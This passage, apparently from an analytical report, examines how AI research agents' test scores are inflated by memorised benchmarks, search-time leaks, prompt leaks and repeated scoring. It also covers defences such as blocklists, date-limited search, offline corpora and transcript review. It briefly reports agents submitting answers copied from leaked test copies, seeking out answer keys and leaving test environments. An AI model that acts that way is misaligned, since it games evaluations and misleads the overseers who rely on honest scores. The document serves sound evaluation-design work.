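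| Model and type of task | Correct without exposure | Correct with exposure | Gain in points | Gain after rewording | Gain after structural change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

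Exposure helped in every case, including when Singh reworded the task or gave its data fields new names. The size of the gains is harder to interpret because the training data repeated each answer record 32 times, which should favor a large effect, but Singh also scaled down the adapters' influence on the model. Singh trained only one adapter for each half, so the study also can't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

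*LeakScale* kept the key the same in all three versions of a task. A reworded ulcer entry would also keep its key, in a sense, because it would still have to mention ulcers and the rival causes. *LeakScale* therefore suggests that rewording a bank's entries won't hide a verdict the agent has learned. It is less relevant to experimental design, because its tasks only require a model to recall a single association.

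Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found that rewording test problems or changing their numbers removed the benefit of having trained on them. They pretrained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with written solutions, and then had the models write out a solution to each problem. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed near those of clean models, which had seen no copies, and at around 100 copies they jumped. On the altered problems, even heavily contaminated models fell back to the level of clean ones.

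Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Schaeffer and colleagues left no fixed key in the reworded problems, and their models had to produce a long solution instead of picking one of four values. Their models were also too small to do the mathematics. Without contamination, the best result they report on the reworded problems is 0.04%, or about two in 5,000. A model that can't solve such problems is unlikely to recognize a familiar one in new words. Yang and colleagues saw memorized content carry over to different wording in much larger models. A capable research agent is closer to those models, so relying on rewording a bank's entries would be unwise.

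Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, accuracy fell by a factor of about 2 in models with little contamination and by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated ones. Solution length also affected how much a model could recall. In the largest model with 316 copies, accuracy dropped by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by about 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

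Schaeffer and colleagues explain this with the model's loss on each token of the memorized solution, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token. At position t, the loss is approximately

L(t) ≈ E + A · t^(−α)

where E, A and α depend on the size of the model and the number of copies. The chance of reproducing the whole solution is e raised to minus the sum of these losses. If E is above zero, each further token cuts that chance by at least a fixed proportion, so long solutions almost never come out intact. If E is close to zero and α is greater than 1, the losses shrink so quickly that their sum levels off, and the model can reproduce a solution of almost any length. Raising the temperature has roughly the effect of dividing α by it, which can push the model back below 1.

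By this reasoning, verdicts are the easiest part of a bank to recall, because a verdict like "infection" is only a token or two long. A full trial protocol is much harder to reproduce, but an agent doesn't need the exact protocol to get credit for the published experiment. A sentence proposing to give antibiotics and count relapses would be enough.

### Training on text that resembles the test

An agent may also train on papers that resemble the ones behind an entry. Spiesberger and colleagues tested something similar with MuSR, a set of 250 reasoning problems. They generated new problems with the same underlying structure as half of the originals and fine-tuned Olmo 3, an already trained model, on them. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it improved just as much on the other half, which had no counterparts in the training data. Similar subject matter was not enough to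 raise the score, since accuracy stayed between 65% and 69% after training on the texts most similar to MuSR that did not duplicate its problems.

In a second experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues used an amount of contamination they estimate to be realistic, based on MBPP. They put four duplicates of each selected MuSR problem into 10,000 training examples and trained three models for ten passes. On the half of the problems with no duplicates in the training set, the contaminated models finished 10 to 11 points ahead of models trained on clean data. The contamination was heavier than four duplicates per problem suggests, because the duplicates covered 125 problems and made up 5% of the training set. For Olmo 3, there was no gap after five passes, and the gap that appeared later was partly due to the clean model getting worse.

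Results on other tests were mixed. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one kind lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Duplicates of MBPP also improved scores on HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which suggests the model learned something about programming in general. Spiesberger and colleagues use "shallow generalization" to mean gains that extend to the rest of a test but not to related tests. Their evidence for it on MuSR is weak, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related test before and after training.

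Suppose a designer keeps some ulcer entries out of training for a final test. If all the entries come from the same kind of medical paper, training on the papers behind the remaining entries could also raise the agent's scores on the held-out ones. The agent might have become better at designing medical trials or just more familiar with how this bank's entries are put together. Testing it on entries from a different field, such as geology, would help the designer tell which, provided the agent could already do reasonably well there.

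### Whether later training erases the exposure

A paper may appear early in a model's training, followed by billions of other documents. Bordt and colleagues studied how much of the effect of early exposure remains. They inserted questions from seven benchmarks into the training text between 4 and 144 times, then compared the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on questions they had left out. They measured the amount of training in multiples of the Chinchilla guideline of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Most developers now train well beyond that guideline, and Meta reportedly used more than ten times as many tokens for Llama 3 70B.

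When a 774-million-parameter model was trained on the Chinchilla amount of data, including four copies of a question raised its accuracy by about 15 points. The effect disappeared with enough further training. In another run, Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions early and kept training a smaller model on fresh text. After a further five times the Chinchilla amount, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on new ones. They also gave a partly trained OLMo-7B four copies of each question from four benchmarks, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. Completing 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain.

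Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The direct contribution of an early step is multiplied at each later step by

1 − γλ

where γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and λ is the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, about 5% of the contribution would be left after 100,000 steps. From calculations like this, Bordt and colleagues estimate that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. They call the method heuristic, since early data also affects the path that later training takes.

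Two of Bordt and colleagues' results are less reassuring for a bank. The model did not completely forget the questions when the later text was the same 100 million tokens repeated, so a developer who trains repeatedly on a fixed collection of papers may not get the benefit of forgetting. Questions spread evenly through training also had a stronger effect on the model than questions bunched near the end, and shuffling the training data will spread out papers on ulcers. However, Bordt and colleagues tested only benchmark questions, and they warn against assuming that models forget other kinds of text at the same rate.

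Schaeffer and colleagues found that fresh text diluted contamination, but that even a single copy of MATH had a measurable effect. It brought most models' loss on the test below 3.594, their estimate of the lowest loss that any amount of clean training could reach. That estimate depends on extending a trend from small models to unlimited computing power. A single copy didn't raise the number of problems solved, so measuring loss can detect exposures that make no visible difference to a score.

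Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered test loss in models that had already been trained on fewer than ten copies of the test and raised it in models trained on more. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the heavily contaminated models were learning general problem-solving but forgetting memorized solutions, and that in small models the forgetting had the larger effect.

The sharpest disagreement is between Bordt and colleagues, who found that the effect of even 144 exposures can fade, and Spiesberger and colleagues, who found large gains when four in 10,000 training examples were duplicates. The results differ partly because Spiesberger and colleagues tested their models straight after fine-tuning, with no later training to weaken the effect. The two groups also make different assumptions about scale. Bordt and colleagues fix the number of copies, so contamination becomes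 a smaller share of the data as training grows, while Spiesberger and colleagues fix the share, which would mean 400 duplicates in a million examples and 400,000 in a billion. A fixed share may be realistic for simple programming exercises, because people keep posting similar ones online. A fixed number is probably more realistic for a bank, because only a limited number of papers discuss a given scientific hypothesis.

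Some evidence comes from large models in actual use. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports tests of four publicly released base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages of training. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a question from one of 20 benchmarks, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer, and none of this had appeared in the input.

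ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval this way, in one case including a typing error from the original. It also reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA and 34.6% of GPQA-Main, two sets of science questions. MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8% of HumanEval, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base 9.1% and Hy3-preview-Base 6.7%, and none of these three reproduced any complete item from the two science sets. When the researchers counted every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first place to last. This adjustment probably overcorrects for the items it catches, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has memorized. It also misses anything the model learned only in paraphrase.

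These results show that later training doesn't always erase test items from a large model. They don't refute Bordt and colleagues, because the researchers had only the finished models and couldn't tell how many copies of the items each was trained on, or when. The wide gap between models on the same old, public test suggests that how a developer handles the data matters a great deal.

The report also covers hidden grading rules, which are closer to a bank's stored predictions. In one task, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that has been through the later training stages, had to harmonize a melody in the style of Bach. When the researchers prompted it to list its instructions, it included four vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked but the task had never mentioned. While solving tasks normally, it stated such rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. The increase is suspicious,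 but music textbooks also give standard ranges for the four voices, so the model could have known these from general knowledge. This doubt would arise far more often with a bank drawn from papers, because almost everything in an entry is also general knowledge in its field.

### Widely discussed and obscure rivals

How often a rival appears in the literature should affect how well an agent knows it. Suppose the ulcer bank also includes an invented rival, proposed in only one paper, that mold in stored grain causes ulcers. The studies have different implications for this rival than for infection, which appears in hundreds of papers.

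| Evidence | Infection, in hundreds of papers | Grain mold, in one paper |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, on filters | Too many different wordings for a text filter to remove | Deleting the paper and its near copies might be enough |
| Singh, on recalling an answer | Enough repetition to make recall plausible, even from a reworded entry | Far fewer exposures than the 32 repetitions tested |
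| Schaeffer and colleagues, on number of copies | The short verdict is easier to recall than any one paper's text | Possibly a faint trace, but probably no change in what the agent writes |
| Spiesberger and colleagues, on similar text | Many papers teach the same experiment in different words | Little direct help, though practice on similar entries may carry over |
| Bordt and colleagues, on forgetting | Repeated reminders throughout training | Probably forgotten, unless the model read it late or many times |
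| *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, on large models | Widespread text is the likeliest to remain | Even a small source can survive in full if a developer trains on it heavily enough |

These are extrapolations, since none of the studies tested knowledge of scientific hypotheses. The number of papers is also only a rough guide to the number of exposures. One paper may appear in the training data as a preprint, a journal article and a database abstract, and its authors usually state the hypothesis several times in each. Some developers also use language models to rewrite training documents in many versions, which Spiesberger and colleagues expect to increase semantic duplication. The training data could therefore contain one paper's hypothesis in dozens of wordings.

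A designer might therefore prefer obscure rivals, but they may turn out to be weak. Rivals often become widely discussed because scientists find them hard to dismiss, and that strength was the reason for taking rivals from the literature.

Adding obscure rivals also does little to keep training from influencing the verdict. An agent that has learned from hundreds of papers that bacteria cause ulcers can reject grain mold as the cause without having read the paper that proposed it.

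## Search tools that find the papers or the bank during a run

A research agent has to search for any papers it needs that the user hasn't supplied. The model's training data ends at its cutoff, and the model may retain almost nothing about an earlier rival hypothesis that appeared in a single paper. Without a search tool, an agent working on ulcers could propose a trial that someone finished last year, or a method of detecting bacteria that doctors have since abandoned.

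The same tool can return any part of the bank. A query about the causes of ulcers could return the paper that proposed infection, the report of the antibiotic trial, a review with the verdict, or the bank itself if someone has posted it online. All of these could be newer than the model. If the trial came out last month and the training data ended a year ago, the agent can still look up the result. Choosing questions that were still open at the cutoff therefore doesn't prevent this acquired contamination.

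Search agents miss many papers, but that keeps only the bank's obscure entries hidden from them. *TaxoBench* (2026) compared the papers that seven agents found on a topic with the papers that experts had cited. The best agent found 20.9% of the cited papers, and the best of three newer agents found 25.1%. Such an agent could easily miss the only paper on grain mold, but it would be much less likely to miss the infection hypothesis, because any one of hundreds of papers would reveal it.

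### Agents that find the test online

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, gave this kind of leak its usual name, search-time contamination. They ran three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 difficult questions written by experts), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA. They logged the web addresses the agents retrieved and flagged any on Hugging Face, a dataset-sharing site, that contained the test's name.

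The agents retrieved a flagged page for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1.0% to 1.2% of those in SimpleQA, and 1.9% to 4.2% of attempts at GPQA questions. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in a copy of the test, and submitted the copy's answer.

Agents might do better on flagged questions simply because those questions are easier. To rule this out, Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. The effect on a whole test is much smaller. A drop of 15 percentage points on 3.4% of the questions would lower the overall score by about half a point.

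These rates depend heavily on the method. Han and colleagues could not detect answers on blogs, forums or other sites, and a matching web address did not always lead to an answer. They also tried search agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

### How much leaked answers add to a score

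*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (June 2026) checked the contents of pages as well as their addresses. The study gave 6,803 medical questions from six tests to Tongyi Deep Research, an openly available agent whose every search could be inspected. It counted leaked metadata (such as a test's name), leaked context and leaked answers separately. A language model judged whether a page contained both the question and the answer. On a sample that people had labeled, the judge found 83% of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms.

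Only leaked answers consistently helped the agent. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, 19% of the agent's provisional answers were correct at the step where it found a leaked answer, and 79% were correct one step later. After it found only the question's context, the share rose from 14% to 26%. Leaked context did not consistently lead the agent to the right answer sooner on the other tests, and the agent often progressed more slowly when it found leaked metadata.

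| Test | Questions | Share whose answer the agent found | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |

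The study estimates the inflation at up to 4% on the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which matches the gap between the agent's overall score (24.8%) and its score on questions where it found no leak of any kind (20.8%). But the agent found the answers to only three of the 149 questions, so leaked answers can explain at most 2 points of that gap. The rest could easily be chance in groups this small.

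On MedXpertQA, search added 12 points even though the agent found fewer than 1% of the answers, so most of that gain must have come from other pages. The study treats a journal article or clinical guideline as legitimate research, even if a reader could deduce the answer from it, as long as the page doesn't repeat the question. That rule is reasonable for a medical exam. In the ulcer example, though, the journal article could be the report of the antibiotic trial, so the rule would treat the pages most likely to reveal a bank's contents as legitimate.

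The study's test of Valyu is a better guide. Valyu is an agent that searches selected sources, including the medical research database PubMed. It found no leaked answers for 100 questions from MedQA, which come from medical licensing exams. But it found leaked answers for most of 100 questions from PubMedQA, which people wrote from PubMed abstracts. The study gives the share as 78% in one place and 65 out of 100 in another. A bank drawn from papers has the same weakness if the agent can search the collection those papers came from.

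### Searching to confirm a guess

An agent that half remembers an answer also knows what to search for. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports experiments from May 2026 on how often this happens. The researchers tested models without tools on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions meant to require long, persistent web browsing, and gave each model four attempts at a question. The best model, MiniMax M2.5, still answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once.

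The researchers then traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every agent, more than half of the queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result. When a search returned a document that supported the right answer, the agents used it less than a third of the time.

In another experiment, the researchers gave agents a fixed collection of documents to search, after removing everything that supported the right answers. On average, models solved 26.1% of the questions without searching and only 6.2% when they searched this collection. The researchers conclude that agents mostly use search to confirm their guesses and do badly when they can't. But the collection still contained misleading documents, so some agents may have dropped a correct guess because they found apparent evidence for a wrong one.

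To separate searching from remembering, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model answered fewer than 2% of them. With search, the eleven models scored between 28% and 43%, which was 14 to 36 points below their scores on BrowseComp. People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones.

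An agent being tested on a bank of rival hypotheses can use search to fill in what it only vaguely remembers from training. If it recalls only that bacteria cause ulcers, it can search for an antibiotic trial and copy the trial's protocol. Its log would show a sensible query followed by careful reading, much like the log of an agent that had its own good reasons to suspect bacteria.

### A small correction on BrowseComp

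Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a correction showing that leaks can have little effect on an overall score. In March 2026, Anthropic applied a better method of detecting cheating to the BrowseComp results for a team of agents and flagged 11 problems that the agents had solved in unintended ways. It blocked the leaks and reran those problems. The agents still solved 8 of the 11, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The same check on Claude Sonnet 4.6 also flagged 11 problems, of which the agents still solved 5, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

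The amount that leaks add to a score is

gain = f · (a₁ − a₀)

where f is the share of questions affected, a₁ is the agent's accuracy on those questions with the leak, and a₀ is its accuracy on the same questions without it. For Opus 4.6, f was 11 out of 1,266, a₁ was 1 and a₀ was 8/11, which gives 0.24 points. The correction was small because the leaks affected few problems and because the agents could solve most of those problems anyway.

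A bank drawn from papers would probably have a much larger f, because every entry has at least one published source. As an invented example, suppose an agent can find the decisive experiment for 60 of a bank's 100 entries. If finding it raises the agent's success rate on those entries from 50% to 90%, its overall score rises by 24 points. The correction could therefore be large here even though it was small on BrowseComp.

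The correction also covers only the leaks that Anthropic detected. Agents have sometimes sought out answer keys or left their test environment, so a designer shouldn't assume that an agent will find the bank only by accident.

### Blocklists

A blocklist prevents the search tool from opening certain web addresses. Anthropic's blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam has 27 pieces of text, and the tool blocks any address that contains one of them. They cover Hugging Face, the exam's own website, several homework-help sites, specific papers and a handful of individual posts. Someone has to discover a leak before adding it to the list. In a February 17, 2026 correction, Anthropic reported three more cases of cheating on this exam that its first check had missed, and lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

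In the ulcer example, the designer could easily block the report of the antibiotic trial and the page that holds the bank. But reviews, textbooks and news stories also contain the verdict, and blocking them all would remove most modern writing about ulcers, just as deleting them from the training data would. The agent then couldn't look up how often ulcers return without treatment, which it needs to decide how many patients to enroll.

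A short blocklist hurts the agent's performance only slightly. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face for every question, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell far less than when they turned search off. A short list is therefore worth using to keep the agent off the bank's own page, even though it can't stop the agent from learning the verdict.

### Date-limited search

A designer could instead limit the search to pages published before the decisive trial. Researchers who test AI forecasters often do this, because they ask about events that have already happened and need to hide the outcomes. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how well it works in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For 393 settled questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, they searched Google and DuckDuckGo with the date limit set to the day each question opened.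 They collected about 100 pages per question on Google and somewhat fewer on DuckDuckGo, and had a language model rate how much each page revealed about later events.

| Result | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing any later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly indicated the answer | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that stated the answer | 41% | 55% |

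The model's ratings matched people's on 76% of the 134 pages that both rated, and most disagreements were between neighboring ratings. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but date limits clearly let a lot through.

El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways that later information gets past the date limit. Some pages keep their original date after their owners update them. For example, a database of missile tests dated 2017 included launches up to 2023. Other pages show new headlines beside an old article. Some state the wrong date for their last update, so checking that date doesn't help. A page can also give away an answer by what it leaves out. If a timeline of US relations with Iran runs to 2025 and mentions no war, a reader can infer that there was none.

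El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. On 93 questions, a model scored 0.242 when it read only pages with no later information and 0.108 when it read the pages that revealed the most. This difference probably overstates the usual effect, because the researchers chose questions whose answers had leaked and gave the model the revealing pages separately, whereas an agent would have to pick them out from many others.

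For the ulcer bank, the designer would have to set the date limit decades back. In this study, older limits let through more pages with later information. On Google, about 46% of pages contained such information when the limit fell in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27% for 2025. El Lahib and colleagues tested no limits before 2021, and the trend may not continue further back, because nobody updates the text of a scanned journal article. However, the publisher's web page for an old article on stress and ulcers may list recent papers that cite it, and one of their titles could reveal the verdict.

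A date limit also keeps the agent from reading about any later advances, such as newer tests for stomach bacteria or better ways to run a trial. The agent would still remember whatever it learned about ulcers in training, so the limit would weaken its research without removing the leak.

### A fixed offline corpus

El Lahib and colleagues recommend replacing live search with a frozen copy of the web from a known date, although they did not test this. The designer has to freeze the ranking of results as well as the pages. El Lahib and colleagues point to a forecasting system that kept only stored pages but let Google rank them, so the ranking still reflected what people find relevant today. In the ulcer example, a live ranking could put an early paper on stomach bacteria at the top because later trials had made it famous.

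Two recent tests use offline collections of papers. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether agents can find the papers that inspired a source paper. The agents search a collection of titles and abstracts that excludes the source paper and anything later, and the underlying models all have training cutoffs before the source papers appeared. In *Reconstruction* (2026), agents try to recover a paper's idea from its bibliography alone, with the entries anonymized and no web search during the run. If the models' reported cutoffs are right, *ScholarCatalyst* keeps agents from getting the source paper through either memory or search. Few banks could use this design, because their source papers would have to be newer than the model.

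For the ulcer bank, a designer could collect the papers available before the antibiotic trials, including those that proposed acid, stress or infection as the cause. The agent would have roughly what a scientist had at the time. It could read about every rival hypothesis and its predictions, but it would have to design the experiment itself. Someone would still need to check the collection for early reports of patients who recovered after taking antibiotics.

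The main drawback of copying a single database is that it leaves out papers a researcher would want. *Paper Circle* (2026), a system that searches several databases at once, gathered 21,115 papers, 80.4% of which could not be retrieved from the database Semantic Scholar alone. This figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the system's own searches determined which papers counted. If the collection holds only titles and abstracts, it will also often lack details such as doses and how doctors confirmed that an ulcer had healed.

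A designer can also remove too many papers. If the collection leaves out every paper that favors infection but keeps those that favor acid and stress, an agent that suspected infection might find no support for the idea and drop it, as in the *LiveBrowseComp* experiment. Its low score would reflect the one-sided collection rather than its skill at designing experiments. A better collection would keep the papers that argue for each rival and leave out only those that report the decisive experiment or its result.

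### Transcript review

The designer can also let the agent search freely, then inspect the transcript. On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript and flag any in which the agent seemed to have found answers online. People then reviewed the flagged transcripts, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases as wrong.

Reviewing runs doesn't restrict the agent's research, but it costs money. The June 2026 study spent $221 on its language-model judge, compared with $637 on running the agents. During reinforcement learning, a designer would have to pay for reviewing every attempt or check only a sample. Review also requires a full record, which some developers don't provide. Gemini Deep Research, for example, shows the pages it visited and a summary of what it found, but very little of the search itself.

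Marking every flagged case as wrong can lower the score too much, because agents might have solved some of those cases without help. If Anthropic had done this with the 11 BrowseComp problems in the multi-agent runs, the score would have fallen to about 85.9%. Rerunning the problems with the leaks blocked gave 86.57%.

In the ulcer example, a reviewer could easily judge an agent that opened the bank, but an agent that read the report of the antibiotic trial would be harder to judge, because reading trial reports is part of a researcher's job. The reviewer could use the method from *LiveBrowseComp* to trace where the idea of giving antibiotics first appeared. If it first appeared in the trial report, the agent found the experiment rather than designing it. If it appeared in the agent's reasoning before any search, the agent may have worked it out from the infection hypothesis or remembered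 it from training, and the reviewer couldn't tell which from the transcript alone.

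## Leaks through the prompt and through repeated scoring

If the prompt contains part of the bank, the agent doesn't have to remember it or look it up. The developer writes the prompt, so these leaks should be the easiest to prevent, but they are easy to overlook because each part of the prompt is there to help the agent understand the task. Repeated scoring can also leak the bank, even if the agent sees none of its text. Every score depends on what the bank contains, so an agent that receives enough scores can learn what earns credit.

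### What a prompt can give away

Papers attached to the prompt are the most obvious leak. A developer might attach a review of ulcer research so that the agent starts with the basic facts. If the designer drew the bank from the same literature, the review probably covers the listed rivals and much of what they predict. Even a reference list can reveal a rival, since paper titles often state findings.

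The wording of the question can also reveal what is in the bank. Asking "How could we test whether bacteria cause ulcers?" instead of "Why do ulcers return after treatment?" reveals the infection hypothesis. Asking the agent to separate "the three leading explanations" reveals how many hypotheses there are.

Developers often include a worked example to show the agent what format to use. If the example separates stress from infection by relieving patients' stress and counting relapses, the agent learns two of the three rival hypotheses and an experiment worth 0.35 bits. An example from another field, such as a test of how a lake basin formed, would teach the format without revealing anything about ulcers.

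When a language model does the grading, its prompt has to include the relevant bank entries. The agent can read them if the developer builds both prompts from one file or leaves the grading code in a folder the agent can open. The grader's comments can reveal just as much. For example, a comment that a trial can't distinguish the acid hypothesis from the stress hypothesis confirms that both are in the bank. Kriz and colleagues used even more explicit feedback in a simulated diagnosis task, where the program lists the diseases that each test result has ruled out. If the bank were hidden, such feedback could name most of the rivals within a few experiments.

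Some agents also save notes at the end of a run and load them into the prompt at the start of the next. After proposing the painkiller trial, such an agent might note that the trial scored 0 bits and that antibiotic trials score higher. The note stays useful as long as the bank stays frozen. Clearing the notes between runs prevents this leak, but it also deletes anything the agent has learned about designing experiments.

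A developer can test whether an attachment reveals rivals to the agent by replacing it with one of similar quality that omits some of the listed rivals. If the agent then stops testing those rivals, it probably got them from the original attachment.

### Co-Scientist and the phage question

A test of Google's Co-Scientist shows how hard it can be to judge what a prompt contributed. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the system, a group of agents, built on the language model Gemini, that propose, criticize and rank scientific hypotheses.

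The test concerned phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a capsid, the protein shell that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. The tail largely determines which bacteria the phage can enter. Bacterial chromosomes contain stretches of DNA called phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or PICIs, which exploit phages to move from one bacterium to another. One type, the capsid-forming PICI or cf-PICI, makes its own capsid but no tail. Biologists had found cf-PICIs in several bacterial species and wanted to know how they crossed between species.

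José Penadés, Tiago Dias da Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London had already answered this in experiments that took several years. They found that cf-PICIs attach the tails of many different phages to their own capsids, which lets them enter many different bacteria. The team had not published the result because a patent was pending, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses*.

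The researchers then asked Co-Scientist how cf-PICIs could spread across species. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that its top-ranked hypothesis was the mechanism the researchers had confirmed. They also found that some of its five highest-ranked hypotheses suggested new lines of research for their laboratories.

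On the favorable reading, Co-Scientist reached the answer by reasoning, because the finding was unpublished and the model could not have memorized it or found it with a search tool. Da Costa told the BBC that the main hypothesis was "a mirror of the experimental results". Penadés and his coauthors go further, suggesting that AI can be a "creative engine" in science. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the result as an independent proposal that matched unpublished work.

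On the skeptical reading, the researchers had supplied most of the answer. Penadés's laboratory had published a paper in 2023 reporting that cf-PICIs take tails from phages to spread, and its title alone reveals this. According to Horizons, Co-Scientist received the team's research question, introduction and reference list. An introduction on this subject would probably cite the 2023 paper, and Co-Scientist could also search the web, so it could have found the paper either way. The research goal also included the fact that cf-PICIs differ from other PICIs, which directs attention to whatever is special about them.

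An agent that knows cf-PICIs take tails from phages and live in many species needs only a short step to propose that they take tails from many kinds of phage. The step looks shorter in hindsight, because an agent without the answer would also have to consider other ways for DNA to cross between species. But the years the team spent are a poor measure of the step's difficulty, because much of that time would have gone into showing that the mechanism was real, which Co-Scientist did not have to do.

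Both readings can be largely right. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons she was not surprised that an AI could combine existing information into new knowledge. The case is good evidence that Co-Scientist can do this when experts have gathered the relevant information. It is weaker evidence that Co-Scientist would have found that information itself, because the people who wrote the question and chose the background already knew the answer and could have steered the system unintentionally.

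Running Co-Scientist on the question alone, without the introduction or the references, would help separate the two contributions. A second run could use background written by biologists who did not know the result.

The same prompt would matter less if the bank rewarded experimental design. Suppose one hypothesis in the bank is that cf-PICIs borrow tails from many phages, and another is that they use one tail that fits many species. An agent that has read the 2023 paper knows that tails matter, but it still has to design an experiment to distinguish the two hypotheses. It might attach tails from different phages to the same capsids and record which bacteria the resulting particles can enter.

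### The dispute over an enzyme system

Penadés's team knowingly chose what to show Co-Scientist. The two sides in a dispute that began in September 2026 disagree about whether any information passed to the AI.

On September 23, Anthropic announced that agents running on its model Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in phages. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) attributes the discovery to Claude "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system centers on a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for enzymes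 of this type and chose 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a series of short DNA repeats beside one of these genes. Anthropic named the system ART, and nobody yet knows what it does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had been studying the same system for years and that he had shared the work with Claude. The New York Times reported his claim in an article that also appeared in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). In The Insider's Russian summary of that article, *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation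 and of a manuscript to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models.

Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team has no access to them. If accurate, those two claims rebut Mestre's complaint. Anthropic also said that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, but his complaint concerns unpublished work. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that Anthropic used his material. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier research had identified the reverse transcriptase, and claims only that Claude recognized the wider system around it.

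Mestre doesn't think training is the most likely explanation. In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News, he says he cannot show that Anthropic took his work. He finds it more plausible that prior scientific knowledge and human direction played a larger part in the search than Anthropic's announcement suggests. If that was a leak, it would be one through the prompt. Anthropic's biologists say they asked Claude to look for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases in a large DNA database. That request specifies the type of enzyme and where to look, though it doesn't mention repeated sequences. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists and that the lead author had worked in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna,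 who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR.

The two groups could also have reached the same result independently. Mestre says his group analyzed data from the same 2022 experiment that, by Anthropic's account, the AI found for itself. Two careful searches of the same data might well find the same pattern. Finkelstein told CNN that this often happens, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

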